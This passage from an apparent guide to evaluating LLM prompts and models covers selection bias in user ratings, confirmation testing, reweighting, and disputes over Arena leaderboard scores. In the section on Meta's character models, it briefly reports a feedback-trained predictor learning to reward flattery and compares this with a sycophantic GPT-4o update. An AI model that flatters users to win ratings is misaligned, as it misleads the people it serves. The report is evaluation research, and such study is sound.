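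A developer should choose a prompt using one set of judgments and check the choice against new ones. With the five prompts, the developer could use 12 votes on each to pick a winner, then stop editing it. New people with new questions would compare the winner with A, and only their votes would count as evidence that it's better. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same separation for automatic searches, with the shortlist fixed before the final evaluation.

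The confirmation round needs enough votes to be useful, and the SPRT described above would suit it well. The test would take about 60 votes on average if the true share were 50% or 65%. A prompt that won the first round by luck would then have about a 5% chance of passing the second.

The best prompt can also fail to rank first in the first round. If 65% of people prefer one of the five prompts to A and the other four are no better than A, the better prompt ranks first only about half the time. The developer may therefore want to send the top two to the confirmation round and test each at a threshold of 0.025.

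New judgments no longer provide an independent check once they have influenced a choice. If the winning variant fails and the developer edits it after reading the new comments, the edited version needs to be tested with different people. So does the runner-up if the developer goes back to it after seeing the confirmation votes. With few volunteers, it makes sense to hold some back from the beginning for these later tests.

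The developer should also log every variant, including those that seemed hopeless after three votes. A useful entry contains the exact prompt and model version, the questions, who judged the answers, the votes and ties, how often the developer checked the results, and why testing stopped. The Stockfish change described above has a record like this. Its author noted that two of the tuned values had failed badly when tested alone, left them out, and linked to the failed test.

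Without a log of the prompts tested, nobody can tell whether a prompt that won nine of 12 votes was the only one tested or the best of 20. The same problem arises when companies test private variants on Arena and publish only the best result, which "Reading votes on community evaluation platforms" covers.

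## Accounting for who chose to respond

A confirmation round with new volunteers guards against choosing a version that won by chance, but not against selection bias if those volunteers come from the same Discord server as the old ones. To correct that bias, or even to judge how large it could be, the developer has to learn something about the people who didn't respond.

### How self-selection changes a rating

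Suppose that a share *q* of users are satisfied and that the response ratio is *k*, so a dissatisfied user is *k* times as likely to leave a rating as a satisfied one. If everyone who leaves a rating does so honestly, then

observed positive share = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

With *q* = 0.83 and *k* = 9.5, this gives 0.83 / (0.83 + 9.5 × 0.17), or 34%. A response ratio of 9.5 would explain the whole gap between 34% and 83% in the deployed system that Morandi and Viswanathan cite.

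| True share satisfied | Positive ratings if *k* = 1 | If *k* = 2.5 | If *k* = 5 | If *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 17% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 62% | 44% | 29% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% | 79% | 66% |

The arithmetic is easier with *odds*, the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one. Self-selection divides the odds by *k*. When 83% of users are satisfied, the odds are 4.9 to 1. Dividing by 9.5 gives 0.51 to 1, or 34% satisfied.

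To estimate the true odds of satisfaction, the developer multiplies the observed odds by *k*, but can't determine *k* from the ratings. If 34% of ratings are positive, the true figure is 34% if *k* is 1, 56% if it is 2.5 and 83% if it is 9.5. The response ratio can also be below 1. If dissatisfied users were half as likely to click as satisfied ones, the 79.8% positive ratings in the Claude conversations described earlier would fit a true rate of 66%.

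If users were evenly split between prompts A and B, but those who preferred B were three times as likely to vote, we would expect B to get 75% of the votes.

### What a thousand responses are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the gap between the average among people who responded and the average in the whole population:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

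Here *f* is the share of the population that responded, and *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 when people are evenly split. *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between people's opinions and whether they responded. It is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to respond. The formula follows from algebra, and its only assumption is that people report their opinions accurately.

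Setting this error equal to the standard error of a simple random sample, *σ*/√*n*, gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size ≈ (*f*/(1 − *f*)) / *ρ*²

Suppose 1,000 of a product's 100,000 users leave a rating, and the correlation is 0.05. Then *f*/(1 − *f*) is about 0.0101, *ρ*² is 0.0025, and the 1,000 ratings are about as informative as four randomly sampled ones. If half of all users have a positive opinion, the error is about 25 percentage points, so about 25% or 75% of the ratings will be positive. An ordinary 95% interval around 25% would run from about 22% to 28%, far from the true value of 50%.

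When only 1% of people respond and opinion is evenly split, a correlation of 0.05 is about half the maximum possible, though it would be tiny for most purposes. The correlation reaches its maximum, about 0.1, only if everyone who responds has the same opinion. A correlation of 0.05 here corresponds to a response ratio of about 3, well within the range a developer might expect.

If another 1,000 users with the same habits left ratings, the correlation would rise to about 0.07, but the effective sample size would still be four.

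As an example, Meng compared a large survey with the result of the 2016 US presidential election and found a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in the survey. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true vote shares. It can't be calculated from a sample alone, because everyone in the sample responded.

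### What the data prove without assumptions

If 1,000 of 100,000 users leave a rating and 750 of them are satisfied, then between 750 and 99,750 of all users are satisfied, or 0.75% to 99.75%. The width of this range always equals the share of users who didn't respond.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply this reasoning to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses, a response rate of 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. (These margins give the typical error in the worst case. They aren't 95% intervals.)

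It is implausible that all the other voters supported the same candidate, so Dominitz and Manski also show the results under milder assumptions. If between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents supported Trump, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If nonrespondents' support for Trump was between zero and ten points lower than respondents', the estimate is 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. This fairly modest assumption is enough to erase Trump's lead. The method is mainly useful because people who apply it have to state what they assume about nonrespondents.

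The bounds are much tighter when most people respond. Suppose the developer had picked 15 users at random and 12 had replied, nine for B and three for A. Even if the other three all preferred A, B would have nine of 15. With these replies, B is certain to have a majority of those invited if the developer invited 17 people or fewer. If the same 12 replies came from an invitation to 500 members of a Discord server, B's share of the 500 could be anything from 2% to 99%. A developer should therefore record how many people they asked as well as how many answered.

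### When a comparison survives

Developers often care more about whether a new variant satisfies more users than about how many users are satisfied overall. Self-selection biases this comparison less if it affects both variants equally.

Suppose the developer runs an A/B test in which 60% of ratings for prompt A and 70% of ratings for prompt B are positive. The observed odds are 1.5 for A and 2.33 for B, so the *odds ratio* is 2.33/1.5, or 1.56. The observed odds for each prompt equal the true odds divided by *k*. If *k* is the same for both prompts, it cancels, so the true odds ratio is also 1.56 and B satisfies more users, whatever the value of *k*.

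Epidemiologists rely on the same fact in case-control studies, where they deliberately recruit a much larger share of sick people than of healthy people, then compare how many in each group had some exposure, such as smoking. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* gives a short proof that selecting people by outcome shifts the estimated level but does not change the odds ratio. According to *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, this is the main reason case-control studies report odds ratios.

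The size of the improvement in percentage points does depend on *k*. Satisfaction rises from 60% to 70% if *k* is 1, but from 88% to 92% if *k* is 5.

A change in who clicks could explain the whole improvement. If satisfied users became 1.56 times more likely to click relative to dissatisfied ones, positive ratings would rise from 60% to 70% with no increase in the number of satisfied users. Something minor could cause a shift of that size, such as B ending its answers with a cheerful "Hope that helps!" or a redesign putting the thumbs-up button in a more convenient place.

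Counting ratings per conversation can expose some of these shifts. Suppose A gets six thumbs up and four thumbs down per 1,000 conversations. If B satisfies more users and clicking habits stay the same, thumbs up must rise and thumbs down must fall, perhaps to seven and three. If B instead gets 9.3 and four, its ratings are also 70% positive, but thumbs down haven't fallen, so clicking habits have probably changed. A result of seven and three wouldn't prove that habits stayed the same, since satisfied and dissatisfied users could both have changed how often they click.

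Strength of feeling can also affect who responds, and a thumbs rating hides it by putting mildly and extremely satisfied users in the same category. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* covers studies that split a continuous measurement into two categories and in which the chance of responding depends on the original measurement. The odds ratio is then biased, though only slightly if that dependence is weak.

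Suppose delighted users rate a response 4% of the time, mildly satisfied users 1% and dissatisfied users 3%. With prompt A, 10% of users are delighted, 50% are mildly satisfied and 40% are dissatisfied, so 43% of ratings are positive. With prompt B, 20% of all users move from mildly satisfied to delighted, and nothing else changes. The positive share of ratings rises to 56%, even though 60% of users are satisfied with either prompt. B is still the better prompt, but a developer would be wrong to report that it satisfied more people.

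The odds-ratio argument applies when different users rate each prompt separately. It doesn't apply to the nine-to-three vote, in which each volunteer chose between the two prompts. If people who like B are more likely to volunteer, that bias doesn't cancel out, because there is only one group of volunteers.

### What thumbs rewarded at Meta

Users choose whether to rate and which answers to rate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems this caused at Meta, where the team developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained small models to predict users' reactions to an answer, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up emoji. In a small study, the thumbs-up predictor largely agreed with the team's main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' choices between answers.

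The predictor still wasn't safe to train on directly. Users often didn't react when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave a thumbs up to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor favored long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and good night, so it learned to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophantic GPT-4o update (see "Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to act on").

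The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could score well using only the kind of conversation, regardless of the answer. The predictor also gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier.

On conversations from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a randomized A/B test, the twelfth version barely changed how regularly people used the characters (+0.05%) and reduced how much they used them by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to the reward model, so it isn't direct evidence against thumbs feedback. Because of the failure, they kept the reaction predictors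 out of reinforcement learning and used them only as extra scores when picking the best of several answers as a training example.

The A/B tests were a better check because Meta assigned users at random and measured their behavior whether or not they clicked anything. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than the version they replaced. But the tests measured engagement, and people can spend longer with a chatbot without being better off. The measure of how much people used the characters also left out anyone who didn't use them during the test, so a version could score lower by attracting many occasional users.

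### Strong opinions and loud groups

Online reviews tend to be polarized, with many five-star ratings, a smaller cluster of one-star ratings and few in between. This is partly because people with strong feelings are more likely to write reviews. Morandi and Viswanathan believe, but don't measure, that users rate language models mainly out of delight or frustration. If they're right, those ratings would be polarized too.

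Suppose 10% of a product's customers would give it one star, 60% three stars and 30% five stars. If 10% of the customers at each extreme write a review but only 1% of those in the middle do, 22% of reviews will have one star, 13% three stars and 65% five stars. The average rises only from 3.4 stars to 3.9, but the reviews make it look as if people love or hate the product, when most customers find it acceptable. A change that slightly annoyed the middle group would hardly show up in the reviews. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the developer can't see that the middle is underrepresented, because there is no middle rating.

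A small group with strong feelings can also dominate the discussion. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the old model, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers got it back.

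When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it attributed its earlier reversal to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who wanted more time to adjust and liked the model's warmth. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Based on an estimated 100 million daily users, Fortune (2026) calculated that this could be about 100,000 people. Even if only one in 100 of them posted a complaint, there would be 1,000 complaints.

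More than 0.1% of users may have preferred GPT-4o in August. Most users couldn't choose it after the change, and those who could had to select it themselves. If 5% of users were paying subscribers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the people with access. OpenAI had also made its newer models warmer in the intervening months, partly in response to the protest, and some of GPT-4o's admirers may have switched or left.

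The protest was good evidence that some people badly wanted GPT-4o, and that was enough to justify offering it as an option. To decide whether to make it the default again, OpenAI would have needed to know what most users wanted, and the protest was poor evidence of that.

### Reweighting the people who did respond

If the developer knows how respondents differ from the target population, they can give more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose 80 experts and 20 newcomers compare the two prompts, and B wins 75% of the experts' votes and 35% of the newcomers', or 67% overall. If only 20% of the product's users are experts, the estimate for all users is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 35%, or 43%, which puts A ahead.

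Statisticians call this *poststratification*. It makes the estimate less precise, because most of the weight now rests on 20 newcomers. The 100 votes are about as precise as 31 unweighted ones, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 60%. With 12 volunteers, a single newcomer might account for 80% of the result.

The method also assumes that within each group, the people who responded have the same opinions as those who didn't. If newcomers who join a Discord server are unusually keen, giving them more weight won't make them represent other newcomers. Dominitz and Manski point out that weighting doesn't help if we know nothing about nonrespondents' opinions. The newcomers who didn't respond could all prefer A or all prefer B, so the worst-case range is as wide as before.

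Reweighting can work well when its assumptions are close to true. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used a poll on the Xbox gaming platform to forecast the 2012 US presidential election. Over 45 days, 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. Unrepresentative responses had also misled the magazine *Literary Digest* in 1936, when it used more than two million of them to predict a landslide against Franklin Roosevelt, who won all but two states.

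Wang and colleagues divided voters into 176,256 groups, one for every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. That left about two respondents per group on average, too few to estimate each group's opinion separately. They used a *multilevel regression*, a model that estimates the effect of each characteristic and pulls estimates based on little data toward the average. The estimate for a young conservative woman in Ohio, for example, also uses responses from other young people, conservatives, women and Ohioans. They then weighted each group by its share of voters in the 2008 exit polls. The day before the election, their national estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the result, and the median error across the states and Washington, D.C., was 1.8 points.

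This is only one election, but it is a strong test because the researchers could check their estimate against the actual votes. However, the estimate relied on unusually good information. A person's party and previous vote predict their next vote very well, and exit polls show how common each combination is. An AI developer may know even more about the population, since usage logs can cover every user's language, subscription and topics. But these characteristics probably predict satisfaction with an answer much less well than a past vote predicts the next one. Reweighting votes from Arena (discussed in "Reading votes on community evaluation platforms") is harder still without details about the voters.

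### Why ratings can't correct themselves

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to correct for some topics attracting more ratings than others and for unhappy users rating more often. Their program groups conversations into topics by similarity of meaning. For each topic, a Bayesian model estimates what share of users are satisfied and how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. The program then averages the satisfaction estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations.

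For each topic, the model has to estimate three quantities from only two useful counts, thumbs up and thumbs down. Suppose a topic has 1,000 conversations, 30 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. Each of the following explanations fits these counts exactly.

| Satisfied users | How often they click | How often dissatisfied users click | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 12% | 2 |
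| 75% | 4% | 24% | 6 |

More conversations wouldn't help the developer choose between them, because the counts would grow in the same proportions. The developer needs information from outside the ratings.

To test the method, Morandi and Viswanathan took 20,000 AI answers from a public dataset that includes scores from GPT-4. They counted the 62.5% of answers that scored at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. They then kept the roughly half of the answers that fell into 18 clear topics and simulated users who rated some of them. These users always rated honestly, but in some topics dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

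The plain average of these ratings was 26%. Correcting only for topic gave 36%. A model that let click rates vary by topic, with little prior information about them, gave 30%, with an interval from 14% to 53%. A model that used the same click rates for every topic gave 85%, which was too high.

The model did much better when the researchers gave it rough prior estimates of how often satisfied users click (about 7% of the time) and of the response ratio (about 2.5). Its estimate rose to 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions with new simulated users, the interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 points wide, and the central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50.

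These results favor the method because the prior estimates were close to the simulation's settings. The simulated click rates for satisfied users averaged 7%, and the middle of the range for the response ratio was about 3. When the researchers removed the extra clicks from dissatisfied users, the plain average was off by 2.5 points and the corrected estimate by 12.5. When they raised the maximum response ratio to 30, the plain average was off by 43 points and the corrected estimate by 13. No real users took part in these tests, so we can't tell from them which of these situations a real product resembles.

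Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers get the prior estimates from their own dashboards. If developers assume that about half of users are satisfied, the response ratio is the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this isn't circular, because the prior is loose enough to allow for other levels of satisfaction. But putting that ratio back into the formula returns 50% whatever the true figure is, so the dashboard adds no information about the level of satisfaction. It could still help in following changes over time if clicking habits stay the same, but the odds ratio does that more simply.

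For the deployed system with ratings of 34%, the correction would give about 56% with the default response ratio of 2.5, not 83%. *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025) gives the higher figure, but it is a public description of the method that the later study builds on, so it isn't an independent check on that method. The ratings are probably too pessimistic, but nobody can tell by how much without asking users who didn't leave ratings.

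### Asking people who stayed silent

The most useful check is to ask a random sample of users who left no rating whether they were satisfied. If 1% of users leave ratings, the other 99% almost entirely determine the overall satisfaction rate. A random sample of 100 of them gives a far better estimate of that rate than 1,000 volunteered ratings that contain only as much information as four random ones.

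Some people in the sample won't answer, so the developer should follow up persistently with a small number of people rather than ask a large number once. If 80 of 100 people reply and 60 of those are satisfied, between 60% and 80% of the 100 are satisfied. If the same 80 replies came from 8,000 invitations, the share of the 8,000 who are satisfied could be anywhere from about 1% to almost 100%. A single question at the end of a randomly chosen session usually gets more replies than a long survey by email.

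The developer can also use the sample to estimate the response ratio. Suppose 34% of ratings are positive, but 83 of 100 randomly chosen silent users say they are satisfied. Dividing the true odds by the observed odds gives a ratio of about 9.5, though sampling error in the 100 answers means it could be anywhere from about 6 to 16. They can use that range to interpret next month's ratings, but need a new sample after changing the feedback buttons or releasing a variant that might affect who clicks.

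If users won't answer, the developer can ask other people to judge a random sample of conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small set of this kind to measure how much bias remains after a correction. Outside judges may miss what the user wanted, but the conversations they judge don't depend on which users chose to respond.

An easier check is to compare people who left ratings with all users, using information the developer has about everyone. If raters are mostly long-standing subscribers who write code, and most users are newcomers who want help with emails, the ratings don't represent most users. The developer can then give newcomers' ratings more weight, if enough newcomers left them. *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* describes the same kind of correction in medical research, where it also requires reliable data on the whole population.

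Comparing results as well as characteristics is even better. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* reports an odds ratio for smoking and a bowel examination of 0.76 among people who agreed to have their medical records linked, and 0.69 in the full dataset, so the people who agreed were a reasonable guide in that case. A developer running an A/B test could compare how often users of each prompt rephrase their question, first among people who left ratings and then among everyone. If B reduces rephrasing among raters but not among other users, its better ratings probably don't apply to those other users. Matching results are reassuring but not conclusive, because people can behave alike and still prefer different answers.

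The developer with 12 volunteers may have no logs, but they can still pick a dozen users at random from the account list, show each of them both prompts' answers to that user's latest question, and keep following up until nearly all have replied. If this group splits six to six, the sample is too small to show that the volunteers were unusual, but the developer should trust it more than the volunteers' nine-to-three vote and ask more users in the same way.

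## Reading votes on community evaluation platforms

A developer who can reach only a few users might look to votes that strangers have already cast on Arena. There are millions of these votes, so sampling error is often small. But selection bias may not be small, because visitors decide for themselves whether to come, what to ask and how often to vote.

### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena compares two anonymous answers and sees the models' names only after voting for one or calling a tie. This keeps voters from favoring a brand they like. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founding paper, calls each comparison a battle. Visitors can also pick two models by name, but those votes don't count toward the rankings.

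Win rates alone would be a poor way to rank the models, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every model a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one beats the other:

chance that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(X's score − Y's score)/400))

For a 20-point lead, this is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)), or about 53%. The table lists other leads and the number of direct votes between the two models that a developer would need for 90% power, calculated with the formula from "Working out how many judgments a comparison needs".

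| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Decisive votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | about 51,000 |
| 20 | 53% | about 3,200 |
| 50 | 57% | about 515 |
| 100 | 64% | about 134 |
| 200 | 76% | about 39 |

A program searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*). Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. Arena therefore fixed one older model at 1,114 points as a reference.

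The Bradley–Terry model can also rank two models that have never been compared directly. If X gets 60% of votes against Y, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If Y does equally well against Z, Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds and predicts 2.25 to 1 for X against Z, or 69%. This works only if one ordering roughly fits all voters. If programmers prefer X and cooks prefer Y, the group that casts more votes determines which model scores higher.

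### Arena in late 2026

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) scored 427 models on its text leaderboard from 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. With that lead, Carbon should win 51% of the votes between them. Against the tenth model, which had 1,501 points, it should win only about 54%. Both margins are much narrower than that of the typical Arena pair in Lee's study, in which 82% of voters preferred the same model.

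The text leaderboard is now a small part of the business. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform. The company grew out of a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. By June 2026, eight months after it launched a paid evaluation service, its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026), that income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't guaranteed to recur.

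Arena sells evaluations to AI labs and also ranks their models. That is a good reason to want rankings that outsiders can check, though it isn't evidence that anyone adjusts the rankings for customers. Arena publishes some of the votes and the code that computes its scores, so anyone can check the arithmetic on the released data, but not whether the voters resemble a particular product's users.

The votes Arena counts have changed. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that began in March, in which the site turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Votes from these battles have counted since May. They come from longer conversations, with more coding and harder requests, and Arena found two new biases in them. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added both factors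 to its statistical model to keep them from distorting the scores, but the mix of questions has still shifted, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same.

### Who casts the votes

Arena describes its voters as a global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but the description includes no figures. Without knowing how many votes come from each group, a developer can't reweight them as the Xbox researchers reweighted their election poll. People who spend their free time comparing chatbots probably know more about AI than most users do, but it is harder to guess how much more they know and how that affects the votes.

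Arena offers separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine, law and software. These rankings group questions by subject, not by who asked them, so a student's homework question about contract law can count toward the legal ranking just as a lawyer's question does. The categories are useful to a developer who knows what users will ask, but they don't show which model lawyers prefer.

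Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested how much the mix of raters matters. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Participants came from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and judged which was better on four qualities and overall. The researchers then used a multilevel model and census weights, much as in the Xbox study.

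Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below the top few, many models were too close to separate. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

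Some of this movement is probably chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. With so little data, models with similar scores can easily swap places. But chance should affect the age, ethnic and political groups about equally, so it doesn't readily explain why ranks moved about twice as much across age groups. A pool of mostly young people could well favor a model that older users like less.

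All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, so the company benefits if people distrust votes from anonymous visitors. Its own panel is also self-selected, since the participants had signed up to do paid studies and earned £9 an hour for this one, and census weights can't fully correct for that. The conversations were unlike those of many products. About 72% were requests for information and only 2.4% were requests for technical help, so HUMAINE offers little guidance to developers of coding tools.

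HUMAINE and Arena can differ widely on the same models. HUMAINE couldn't clearly separate Magistral Medium from Grok 4, but on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, Grok 4 was 160th and Magistral Medium 293rd. The disagreement shows that two large pools of raters can produce different results. It doesn't prove that either pool is unrepresentative, because the projects also differ in what the voters asked, how long they talked and how the analysts treated style.

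### Tastes within Arena

Arena's visitors also differ among themselves. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what people value in an answer. On average, voters favored models that scored well on knowledge tests. Their tastes differed mostly over style, such as an answer's length, readability, amount of formatting and tone.

Preferences also changed with the task. Voters liked more complex language in answers about mathematics and coding, but usually disliked it in practical advice. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or guidance. Models with high scores on coding tests did better on coding questions and worse on writing and casual conversation, perhaps because training for coding had weakened those other skills.

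Caoui's study is a preliminary draft and covers only people who chose to vote on Arena. To estimate how much ordinary users had gained from newer models, Caoui replaced Arena's mix of questions with one that resembled ChatGPT use. A developer with usage logs could do something similar by giving more weight to the Arena categories that their own users need. This would correct for differences in the questions asked, but not for other differences between Arena's voters and the developer's users.

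These differences in taste matter more to the developer comparing prompts A and B than to someone comparing an old model with a much stronger one. Two prompts for the same model often differ mainly in length, tone and formatting, which are the things Arena's voters disagree about.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Companies can use Arena as the developer uses volunteers, by trying several variants and keeping the one that does best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice using data from two million battles. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. A company could see every variant's score and publish only the best one.

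The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high (see "Comparing several variants and checking results repeatedly"). To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

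Sampling error would explain the first result without any fault in Arena's scoring. The uncertainty on each score was about 21 points either way. With that much uncertainty, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point difference isn't surprising. A company that published only the higher of two such scores would overstate its model's score by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to explain by chance alone.

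Singh and colleagues also simulated testing more variants. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the main text of their paper, but about 100 points from testing ten in a summary box. These figures are inconsistent, and both depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary.

The researchers had a stake in the outcome because several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that had submitted models to Arena and competes with the companies they criticized. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in unusually few battles.

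### What Arena disputed

Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped. That is correct, and it means the experiment doesn't show that Arena scored the same model inconsistently. But Singh and colleagues were arguing that a company allowed to choose between two scores will choose whichever came out higher by chance, which it can do even when the intervals overlap.

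Arena objected that the simulated figures for the size of the gain came from an arbitrary assumption, not its data. In its own simulation, the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gained around 11 points. Arena added that the gain disappears as new people vote on the released model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, explains that Arena simulated identical submissions.

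A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. A model with about 3,000 votes usually has an interval of plus or minus 11 or 12 points, so its standard error is about 6 points. The best of 50 identical models should score about 13 points too high. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is far more than sampling error would produce with that many votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

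The two sides were therefore largely estimating different things. Arena measured how much a company gains from luck, and that gain fades with new votes. But a company that tests variants that really differ can also find the one Arena's voters like best, and new votes from similar people will confirm that choice. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But if Arena's voters and the model's eventual users want different things, the company has fitted its model to the wrong population.

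Meta submitted one version of Llama 4 to Arena under an experimental name and released a different one to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A developer who downloaded Llama 4 because of that version's score would have got a different model.

The other disagreements concerned access:

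- Singh and colleagues argued that only a few favored companies knew they could test many variants. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many as the system could handle. It also promised to state explicitly that multiple variants were allowed, which suggests that the earlier wording had left some room for doubt.
- Arena said that open models received 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this dispute is about definitions. The paper separates fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, from models that publish only their trained weights, with 29.7%. Together they make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.
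- The researchers found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while a smaller company's models never exceeded 3.3%. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and explained that this made the site more pleasant to use. Both the unequal treatment and the reason for it can be real.
- In one experiment, training a model partly on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model with Arena-like questions, but it doesn't show how many places the model would gain on the real leaderboard.

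Some of Arena's rules have since changed. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of models retired from battles from June 2025. Since September 2025, models that companies tested privately before release have carried a "preliminary" label until enough new people vote on them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires companies that want an early score on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

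Arena didn't adopt the researchers' main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company could test at once. It still gives the variants' scores only to the company, so a new model's published score may be the best of 27. The preliminary label makes a lucky score less of a problem, but it doesn't help with a model that has been fitted to Arena's voters.

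### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leaderboard. In an older dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In both of the votes whose removal changed first place, the second-placed model had lost to an opponent ranked below 40th. Without those losses, it moved just ahead of the leader.

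The dataset contains about 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes, so testing them all would take too long. The researchers instead estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores to check that the order changed. The method may miss some small sets of votes that would change a ranking, but the changes it finds are real.

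These results don't measure sampling error, though they are easily mistaken for a measure of it. Suppose 10,000 people compare prompts A and B, and B wins by 5,010 votes to 4,990. Removing 21 of B's votes would put A ahead, but removing 21 votes at random would do so only if all 21 were for B, which has a probability of about one in two million. Yet if 50.1% of people prefer B, a new sample of 10,000 would put A ahead about 42% of the time.

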